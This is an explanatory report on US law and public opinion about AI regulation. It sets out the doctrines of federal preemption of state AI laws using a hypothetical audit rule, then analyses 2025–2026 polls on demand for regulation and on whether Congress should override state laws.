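# Public demand for AI regulation in the United States and the dispute over federal preemption of state laws

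## How federal and state law divide the power to regulate AI

The United States has no general federal statute on artificial intelligence, but it has many state laws. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, put the total at nearly 100 measures in 38 states in its coverage of the White House's 2026 proposals to Congress. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in June that Congress had stalled while the states continued to act. State lawmakers had backed away from their broadest bills and turned to narrower ones on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what AI developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

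The White House and much of the technology industry want federal law to displace some or all of these state laws, which lawyers call preemption. So far Congress has not passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main attempts of the past year as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. In January 2027 the question passes to a House with a Democratic majority, where the leading bill is moving toward protecting stricter state rules.

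### Where each government gets its power

A state legislature can pass laws on health, safety or fraud without a specific grant of power from the Constitution. Courts call this general authority the police power. The Tenth Amendment protects it by leaving to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, lists running elections, licensing professionals and protecting public health among those powers in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025).

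Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The most relevant one for AI is the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". AI companies sell the same products across the country, so this power almost certainly covers them.

The federal and state governments can regulate the same company at the same time, and their rules sometimes conflict. When they do, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes it "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, traces the doctrine of preemption to that clause.

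A state law can be preempted only if it conflicts with a federal law, and a president cannot make federal law alone. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, points out that an executive order is not a law. It can announce a policy and instruct federal officials, as Executive Order 14365 did in December 2025 when it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but generally only where Congress has given it that power.

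### One audit rule under different kinds of preemption

Suppose a state requires every company that trains a powerful AI model to undergo an independent safety audit once a year, and Congress then passes a law requiring such an audit every two years. Would the state requirement still apply?

A state law requiring annual AI audits would probably survive a federal AI law that does not mention state law, because a company that hires an auditor every year complies with both. The Supreme Court has also often applied a presumption against preemption, under which federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress's purpose to override them was "clear and manifest". But the Congressional Research Service lists several cases in which the Court ignored this presumption, and in 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply where Congress has written an explicit preemption clause.

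Express preemption occurs when a clause in a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. Courts must then decide which state laws the clause covers. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years and barred any state audit requirement "in addition to, or different than" the federal one, a phrase already used in statutes on meat and medical devices. A state law requiring yearly audits would be preempted, even though companies could easily comply with both laws. The Supreme Court read the phrase that way in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's slaughterhouse rules. A state law that copied the federal rule word for word would not be preempted, and the state could normally even let injured people sue for damages that federal law does not offer.

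Small changes in a preemption clause's wording can greatly affect which state laws it displaces. A clause that preempts state "requirements" ordinarily covers common law duties, which judges rather than legislators have developed, such as the duty of care in negligence. A clause in the federal boat safety statute that preempted "a law or regulation" did not cover those duties.

Courts can also infer preemption without an express clause, or beyond the scope of one. This is called implied preemption. One form is field preemption, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves the states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is a standard example. If Congress built a complete licensing system for AI models and made the two-year audit one part of it, a court might decide that Congress had reserved all regulation of model safety for the federal government.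 The state's yearly audit would then be preempted. So would a state law that copied the two-year rule exactly, because field preemption displaces even state laws that agree with the federal one. Courts are wary of finding field preemption, and the Supreme Court has held that a detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself.

The other form is conflict preemption, and its simplest version is impossibility, when nobody can comply with both laws. The Court's example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8 percent, which together rule out every avocado. A company could comply with both the yearly audit requirement and the federal law, unless the federal law also forbade companies to open their models to auditors more than once in two years.

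Obstacle preemption, the harder version, applies when a state law gets in the way of Congress's "full purposes and objectives". An AI company would argue that Congress chose two years deliberately to hold down costs, and that a yearly audit upsets that balance. The state would reply that two years was only a minimum. Two car-safety cases suggest how a court might choose between these arguments. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had given carmakers a choice of restraint systems so that airbags would come in gradually, and the Court threw out a claim that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), regulators had again offered a choice, this time between types of seatbelt, but the Court let the claim go ahead because the choice had not been an important aim of the regulation. The fate of the yearly audit would therefore depend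 on why Congress settled on two years, which may not be clear from the statute's text. Justice Thomas rejects obstacle preemption for roughly that reason.

Preemption can also be partial. Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum, and states may be stricter but not weaker. The state's yearly audit requirement remains in force, but a state that required an audit only every three years could not exempt anyone from the federal audit. Under ceiling preemption, federal law sets a maximum that states may not exceed, so the yearly audit requirement is preempted.

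A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal audit requirements differ only in frequency. It is harder to apply if a state requires a much more thorough audit but only every three years, because someone must then decide which law is stricter. Some consumer-finance statutes assign that decision to a federal agency, and forbid the agency to find a state law inconsistent with the federal one if the state law gives consumers greater protection. Broadband Breakfast raised the same question about the floor that one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, proposed in November 2026.

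A moratorium temporarily bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws, with or without a federal rule to replace them. Under a five-year moratorium, a state that requires yearly audits could not enforce that requirement until the five years ended. If Congress passed the moratorium without a federal audit rule, nobody would have to audit anything in the meantime. The moratorium that the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025 included no federal rule to replace the state laws. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that it strained the constitutional limits of preemption because it would have barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal one.

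Most serious proposals also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the preemption clause leaves in force. If Congress made its two-year audit a ceiling but saved state negligence law, states could no longer require a yearly audit, but a person injured by a carelessly tested model could probably still sue the company in state court. A savings clause doesn't guarantee this. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had one, and the Court used it to narrow the express preemption clause but still rejected the claim under implied preemption.

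Here is how the yearly audit fares under each kind of preemption, next to a second state's law that merely copies the federal two-year rule:

| Kind of preemption | Yearly state audit | State copy of the two-year audit |
|---|---|---|
| Express ("in addition to, or different than") | Falls | Stands |
| Implied: field | Falls | Falls |
| Implied: impossibility | Stands | Stands |
| Implied: obstacle | Depends on why Congress chose two years | Probably stands |
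| Floor | Stands | Stands |
| Ceiling | Falls | Stands |
| Moratorium | Suspended | Suspended |

### Constitutional limits on both governments

The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule that courts infer from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, for example by requiring the yearly audit only from companies based elsewhere. Courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court made such challenges hard to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, but they can still succeed. Fisher (2026), in *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*,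 reported a ruling against a state internet law on this ground.

Under the anti-commandeering rule, which the Supreme Court draws from the Tenth Amendment, Congress cannot order a state to pass a law, order it not to pass one, or force its officials to run a federal program. Congress can require AI companies to undergo audits and can override state rules that conflict with that requirement, but it cannot make a state agency conduct the audits.

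Congress may attach conditions to the money it offers states if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and are not coercive. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to add conditions of its own. Bullock thought that if the Commerce Department withheld broadband grants from states over their AI laws, the states could plausibly argue that it lacked this authority.

### Whom a law covers, and whether it singles out AI

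Statutes and bills on AI usually distinguish developers from deployers. A developer trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system on or for other people, such as a hospital that uses a language model to decide which patients to see first.

The current federal bills aim to preempt state rules on AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as drafted in July would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would leave state rules on deployers and users alone. The bill would therefore block the hypothetical yearly state audit of frontier developers, but it would allow a state law requiring the hospital to tell patients about its software. (A frontier model is one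 of the most capable general models, usually defined in law as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.)

The line between developers and deployers is harder to draw in practice than in a definition. The same company may train a model and run the chatbot built on it, and a bank that heavily retrains a model it bought may have become a developer without meaning to. If courts read "developer" broadly, federal law could also preempt state protections that a savings clause was meant to preserve.

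Laws that apply to AI can also be divided into AI-specific laws and generally applicable ones, such as those on fraud or negligence, which cover AI along with everything else. Preemption bills and other proposals often exempt generally applicable laws, and supporters cite this exemption in defending the proposals. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that existing law on discrimination and fraud already covers much of what people fear from AI, so a moratorium would not leave AI unregulated. Just Security counters that state legislatures passed AI laws because they had examined existing law and judged it insufficient.

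The exemption for generally applicable laws has no clear boundary. California's SB 53, which imposes safety and disclosure duties on frontier developers, is plainly AI-specific. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made voices easy to clone. Bullock (2025) uses both examples in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* and expects courts to disagree about laws like the ELVIS Act. The closest guidance may come from *Oneok v. Learjet*, a 2015 natural gas case in which the Supreme Court held that a state's antitrust law escaped field preemption because the state had not "aimed" it at gas companies. If judges applied that test to AI, the ELVIS Act might be more vulnerable to preemption than its wording suggests.

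### Terms for reading a poll

Both sides of the preemption dispute claim public support. The evidence comes from surveys, which vary a lot in quality.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A pollster might draw home addresses at random from a postal list and invite one adult from each. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards, and nobody can calculate the chance that a given American ended up in it. Opt-in panels are cheaper and faster, and they can give good estimates, but the pollster has to assume that the volunteers resemble everyone else after correcting for the obvious differences.

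Pollsters use weighting to correct for differences between their respondents and the population. If college graduates make up 35 percent of adults but 50 percent of respondents, the pollster gives each graduate's response a weight of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 and each non-graduate's a weight of 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. Probability samples also need weighting because many of the people selected never answer. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster weights on. If people who worry about AI are more willing to take a survey about it, adjusting for education will not remove that bias.

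The margin of error measures the luck of the draw. By convention pollsters choose it so that, over many repeated random samples, the true figure would lie within the margin of the poll's result 95 percent of the time. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 300, say the independents in that same poll, it is

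1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.057,

or about 5.7 points. So 54 percent support in the full sample points to a real majority, with a range of roughly 51 to 57. The same 54 percent among the 300 independents does not, since the range runs from about 48 to 60. Comparing two subgroups of 300 with each other is shakier again, because both figures can be off, and the margin on the gap between them is about 8 points.

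Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. The formula has no strict justification for opt-in panels, although pollsters often publish a figure for them. Margins of error also don't account for badly worded questions, which may well be the larger problem in polling on AI regulation.

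## How much regulation of AI Americans say they want

In 2026, about two-thirds to three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that they wanted more regulation of AI or that the government had done too little to regulate it. Around one in ten wanted less. The majority included most Republicans and most people who use AI every day. Most Americans still favored more regulation when the question mentioned a downside, though pollsters tend to describe the downside vaguely.

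*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the best evidence on the general question because the center uses a probability panel and has asked it the same question twice. The center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of the 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 68 percent said too little, 22 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. The margin of error after weighting is 3.5 percentage points.

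In February and March, 65 percent had chosen "too little." The rise is too small to be sure of, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Most of the sample took part both times, so Annenberg could also compare each person's two answers. That comparison points to a rise of about 3 points but doesn't quite rule out no change.

University of Southern California researchers got a higher figure in October. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported that 76 percent of 2,980 adults in the university's nationally representative panel thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The 8-point difference between the two universities' results is weak evidence that this view became more common over the summer, because they use different panels.

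Other polls ask whether people want more or less regulation. In October, 66 percent wanted more and 12 percent wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research. A June poll by The Center Square, a right-leaning news service, found that many respondents thought there was too little regulation (Rice, *Poll: Americans say 'too little' AI regulations*, 2026).

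Demand for regulation has probably grown a little. Navigator's 66 percent was up six points from December 2025. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58 percent said the government had not gone far enough and 21 percent said it had gone too far. The surveys' wording differs too much to treat these numbers as a single trend.

The longest-running survey series with consistent wording measures how Americans feel about AI rather than how much regulation they want. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52 percent of 3,488 adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That figure rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent by August 2023, and has changed little since.

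Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew found 63 percent saying so in February 2026. A September poll by the AP-NORC Center, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Support for specific rules

People who want "more regulation" may not want any rule that a legislature is likely to pass. The most detailed list of specific proposals comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which favors stronger oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11. Of these, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent opposed it. A formal review process before release had 65 percent support and 19 percent opposition. Federal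 national-security testing of the most capable models had the least support of the three, with 59 percent in favor and 23 percent against.

The institute's most widely reported figure, 68 percent support for formal review, came from a different kind of question, in which voters chose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach, which 20 percent preferred. In similar pairings, 65 percent preferred required government review and 22 percent preferred voluntary review, while 62 percent wanted the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards.

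Gallup surveyed Americans about AI in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Fewer thought the government (48 percent) or each company (37 percent) should do it. General approval of rules can mislead, since 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54 percent said the government should write them. Almost as many, 53 percent, wanted companies to draw up a shared set of rules. Some people evidently wanted both, since the percentages add up to more than 100.

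These duties fall on developers, but Johns Hopkins University researchers asked about one that would fall mostly on deployers, such as hospitals and schools. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), more than 73 percent of 2,122 adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and extended to people with the most favorable views of AI. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt the kind of state law that creates such a right.

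The evidence on liability and child protection is more indirect. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 8 percent of voters chose a "no regulation" option that placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while 78 percent chose mandatory safety and security standards. That suggests few voters want to shield developers, but the question did not separate liability from other issues. Annenberg found that 61 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on children's online safety over the next ten years and 11 percent expected a positive one. Parents and legislators could read that as a demand for action, but Annenberg did not propose any particular rule.

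Most people do not want to stop AI altogether, though a poll can easily seem to show that they do. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 percent chose the ban. When the choice was between the ban and mandatory standards, 21 percent chose the ban. The second figure seems closer to what people want, because respondents had a middle option.

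### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but most Republicans want it too. The table below gives the share of each group who said the government does too little (Annenberg and the University of Southern California) or who wanted more regulation (Navigator).

| Group | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | Navigator, October 2026 |
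|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68% | 76% | 66% |
| Democrats | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| Independents | 61% | 72% | 56% |
| Republicans | 58% | 68% | 61% |
| Frequent AI users | 63% | 73% | 62% |
| Non-users | 71% | 76% | – |

The figures for independents are imprecise. Annenberg counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, so the summer sample had only 157 independents, with a margin of error of around 10 points.

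The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences on its main safety items negligible, which is fair for some items but not all. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of export controls (72 percent to 61) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 percent to 65). On formal review, which 68 percent of respondents supported overall, Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reports a 12-point gap, with 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans in favor.

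In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but similarly large shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

Age has no consistent effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to say the government had done too little, at 74 percent, and those aged 30 to 49 were the least likely, at 64 percent. But in a Fox News poll of voters in May 2026, 69 percent of those under 30 considered regulating AI urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and older. The youngest voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute were also the least likely to prefer mandatory federal review to a voluntary process, at 50 percent.

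Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and older. Perhaps many young people dislike where AI is going but have less faith that federal review would help. The different samples may also explain part of the conflict between the polls, since the AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels and both it and Fox polled voters, while Pew and Annenberg used probability panels of adults.

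People who use AI want rules nearly as much as people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, the heaviest AI users were 8 points less likely than non-users to say the government had done too little, but a gap of up to about 9 points could be chance in groups of this size. In the University of Southern California's October survey, people who use AI less than monthly were the most dissatisfied (84 percent), and daily users and non-users differed by only 3 points. Even among people who told Navigator they love AI, 57 percent wanted more regulation.

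### Agreeable answers and limited knowledge

Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a proposal inflate support, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute used this format for its three most popular items. Agreement ranged from 82 percent for not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it to 86 percent for an off switch. Few people would object to an off switch in the abstract, and the question did not say how one would work.

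A forced choice between two policies reduces acquiescence because respondents cannot agree with both. The institute asked about formal review in both formats, which allows a rough check. Support was 65 percent when voters could support or oppose the proposal and 68 percent when they had to choose between it and a lighter-touch approach. If acquiescence were creating the majority, support should have been much lower in the forced choice.

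The check isn't perfect, because the second question also compared the review to the one for new drugs, which is familiar and fairly popular. Oddly, Republican support barely changed between the two formats (66 and 64 percent), while Democratic support rose from 64 to 76 percent. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so their margin of error is more than 5 points and small partisan differences in this poll are unreliable.

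The public's limited knowledge of AI is harder to dismiss. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68 percent of adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier, but people do not always judge their own knowledge well. When Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and less than half of one percent named AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants tight controls on advanced AI, described public knowledge as "broad, but not deep".

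Respondents need some idea of what the government has done to judge that it has done too little. Annenberg's questionnaire did not test for this knowledge, and it seems unlikely that many Americans could describe their own state's AI laws. Respondents who said "too little" were probably expressing a general sense that nobody is in charge. Legislators can reasonably take that as permission to act, but it gives them little guidance on details such as whether audits should happen every year or every two years.

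Still, people hold moderately stable opinions about AI rather than making up their answers on the spot. Annenberg reinterviewed 1,241 respondents after about four months. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centers nearby, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relationship. Annenberg did not publish the correlation for the regulation question.

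### Safety rules against speed and the race with China

Opponents of strict regulation argue that it would slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Poll questions that leave out this possibility make regulation seem to have no drawbacks, so several pollsters have included a drawback in theirs. One is the Quinnipiac University Poll, whose September results appear in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, according to *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes the question that deals most directly with China, from a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters.

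| Pollster and date | Safety option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |
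| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% to 19% |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | Avoid stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |

In every poll, more people chose the safety option than the alternative, usually by a wide margin. Partisan gaps were modest in two of these polls. In Gallup's, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping the rules, and in Fox's, 83 and 77 percent favored protecting the public. The gap was clearer when Change Research mentioned China. Republicans were more resistant to stricter rules than Democrats or independents, although more Republicans still favored them than opposed them. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March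 2025, majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive.

Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent of Americans wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. More than three-quarters therefore chose an answer that treats slower progress as the aim of policy. These people don't see the slower development in the Gallup and Quinnipiac trade-off questions as a drawback, which helps explain why the margins are so lopsided.

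The wording of the questions also encourages support for regulation. Almost nobody opposes "protecting the public interest." Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, which implies that adequate ones already exist, and it combined AI safety with data security, which people worried about long before chatbots. None of the questions in the table specifies how large the sacrifice would be, so we can't tell from these polls whether a respondent who accepts "slower" development would still accept it if it meant waiting two more years for a cancer drug.

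How much Americans appear to care about beating China in AI also depends on how pollsters group the answers. Gallup reported that 79 percent thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43 percent thought American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent thought it somewhat important. Together, these groups make up 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure.

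Republicans are more likely than Democrats to feel strongly (54 percent against 34 percent), and people 65 and over are more likely to than adults under 30 (56 percent against 26 percent). A third of Pew's respondents were not sure whether the US or China was ahead in AI.

Other costs could affect support for regulation more than speed does. In a February survey that treated AI regulation as a free-speech question, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) found that 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation. FIRE campaigns against restrictions on speech and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for safety rules, and each asked about the danger it worries about most. Their findings are compatible, because someone can want companies to test their models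 and also fear that officials will use AI laws to silence critics.

### Confidence in the government to regulate

Most of the people asking for regulation doubt that the government can do it well. In February 2026, 67 percent of adults told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence. Fox News found that 36 percent of voters were confident in January 2026 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39 percent in 2023, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

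Pew's overall figures changed little between 2024 and 2026, but opinion within each party changed a lot. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The most likely explanation is that the presidency changed hands, since people's confidence depends partly on who is running the government.

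The same problem probably affects the question about whether the government has done too little. Some of the 80 percent of Democrats who told Annenberg it had may have been criticizing the Trump administration in general. That explanation works less well for the 58 percent of Republicans who gave the same answer while their own party held the White House, so the Republican figure is stronger evidence of a real demand for rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults thought neither party could do a good job with AI.

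People distrust companies as well as the government, so their distrust of the government doesn't lead them to support leaving companies alone. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 59 percent told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

People who distrust both might prefer an outside body, but their support for any particular one depends heavily on the question. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported in October that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That month, Navigator asked people to pick from a list the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it. Only 33 percent picked a new federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, while 48 percent picked independent experts from outside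 both the government and the industry. AI companies and an international organization got 21 percent each, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

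## What polls show about federal and state rules

More Americans want the federal government to lead on AI regulation than want the states to. Most voters also oppose stopping states from passing AI laws, at least in polls that advocacy groups have paid for. Supporters of preemption cite the first finding and opponents cite the second, but the two are compatible. The polls don't settle whether people would want to keep stricter state laws after Congress passed its own, because the answers change with the wording of the question.

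### The questions and their sponsors

Most groups that have polled on preemption already had a position on it. For example, TechNet, a technology trade association that wants a single national framework, hired the pollster Morning Consult to conduct the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), from June, and the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from November.

The other sponsors mostly oppose preemption. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, released *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) while leading a coalition against the proposed ten-year moratorium. The conservative Institute for Family Studies worked with YouGov on *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) and, that November, on *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. The NDAA is the annual defense bill, to which Republican leaders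 hoped to attach preemption. Two of the institute's researchers, Toscano and Stone, later surveyed almost 6,200 voters for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *National AI Toplines* (2025) is a poll by Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group that was campaigning to keep preemption out of the defense bill.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has no comparable stake, and its survey is the only one in the table below that uses a probability sample.

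| Sponsor and date | Question | Result | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Put a ten-year bar on state AI regulation in the budget bill? | 59% oppose | – |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | "Block states from regulating A.I. for ten years"? | 55% oppose, 18% support | 27% |
| TechNet, June and November 2025 | "A single national development policy" or 50 states "mandating their own"? | 71% national, 29% states (both times) | Not offered |
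| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Add a provision to a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI? | 57% oppose, 19% support | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no | 12% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | A federal minimum that states may exceed, or a single standard that they may not? | 53% minimum, 34% single standard | 13% |
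| Demand Progress, November 2025 | If Congress sets a standard, should states still be able to add rules? | 56% yes, 31% no | 14% |
| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | Should states be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home? | 62% yes | – |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Which government should "take the lead" on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% state | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should states be free to regulate, free until Congress legislates, or barred? | 20% free, 50% until Congress acts, 16% barred | 14% |

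TechNet never asked voters whether Congress should stop states from passing AI laws, which is what its critics object to. The groups that did ask about a bar on state laws all had reasons to want voters to oppose it.

### How voters can want one national policy and still oppose blocking the states

Two polls from June 2025 seem to contradict each other. On June 3 and 4, Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters to choose between one national AI policy and fifty state policies, "even if neither is exactly right," and 71 percent chose the national one. Two weeks later, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation to block states from regulating AI for ten years. Eighteen percent supported it and 55 percent opposed it.

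If both polls are roughly right about the same electorate, at least 26 percent of voters want a single national policy and also oppose the ten-year bar, because the two majorities add up to 126 percent. The overlap would be that small only if every voter who preferred state policies also opposed the bar. Some of them were surely unsure, so the true figure is probably higher.

A voter can consistently hold both views, because the two polls asked about different things. TechNet asked what the rules should eventually look like and did not mention what would happen to existing state laws. The Institute for Family Studies asked about a bar on state regulation with no federal rules in exchange. A voter who wants strict rules might well prefer one law covering every company in the country, but still refuse to give up their state's chatbot law while waiting for it.

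Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* described the politics in Washington in much the same way after preemption failed to get into the defense bill. It argued that almost everyone preferred federal regulation, but that the idea of overriding state laws "without a meaningful federal substitute" was dead.

Other answers support this reading. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option that TechNet's question ruled out. Even in TechNet's June poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards would be crucial for companies operating in several states and could still leave each state free to deal with local concerns. That figure is surely too high, because the statement combines two claims and agree-or-disagree questions inflate support, but the result hardly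 shows that voters want the states to stop regulating AI.

The polls also differ in what kind of regulation they ask about. TechNet asked about the *development* of AI, while Toscano and Stone asked about its *use* in businesses and homes. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction between developers and deployers. Few respondents probably had that distinction in mind, and no pollster in the table asked directly whether Congress should override state rules for developers and leave other state rules in place.

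### What should happen to state laws once Congress acts

In a Demand Progress poll, the prospect of a federal standard evidently did not reduce support for state AI rules. When asked only about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, 52 percent of likely voters said states should be allowed to make their own laws. Later in the survey, the pollster raised the argument that blocking state rules would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, and 56 percent sided with the states. This is rough evidence that voters don't oppose preemption only because they would lose protections and get nothing in return.

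The poll also offered a federal floor as an option. Overall, 53 percent preferred the floor and 34 percent a single standard that states could not exceed. Democrats chose the floor by 61 to 24 percent, but Republicans chose the single standard by 46 to 38.

By contrast, half of the voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) said that states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation," the most popular answer in both parties. The institute added these voters to the 20 percent who would simply let states set their own rules, and reported that 70 percent wanted states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could just as fairly add them to the 16 percent who would bar state regulation outright, and report that two-thirds of voters think state authority should end when Congress acts or sooner.

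Part of the disagreement comes from the answer options. The AI Policy Institute's poll did not include an option for federal minimum standards that states could exceed, so people who wanted both federal rules and stricter state ones had no obvious answer to pick. Some probably chose "until Congress passes federal legislation" because it sounded like a compromise.

Demand Progress's result also has problems. The floor question came near the end, after three questions that described preemption as something Republicans wanted to put in the defense bill. That description may have made Democrats more likely to side with the states and Republicans less likely to. The number of respondents had also dropped from 2,257 to 1,529 by then. If people who cared less about AI were more likely to quit, the remaining sample would overrepresent people who cared more, and weighting might not fix that.

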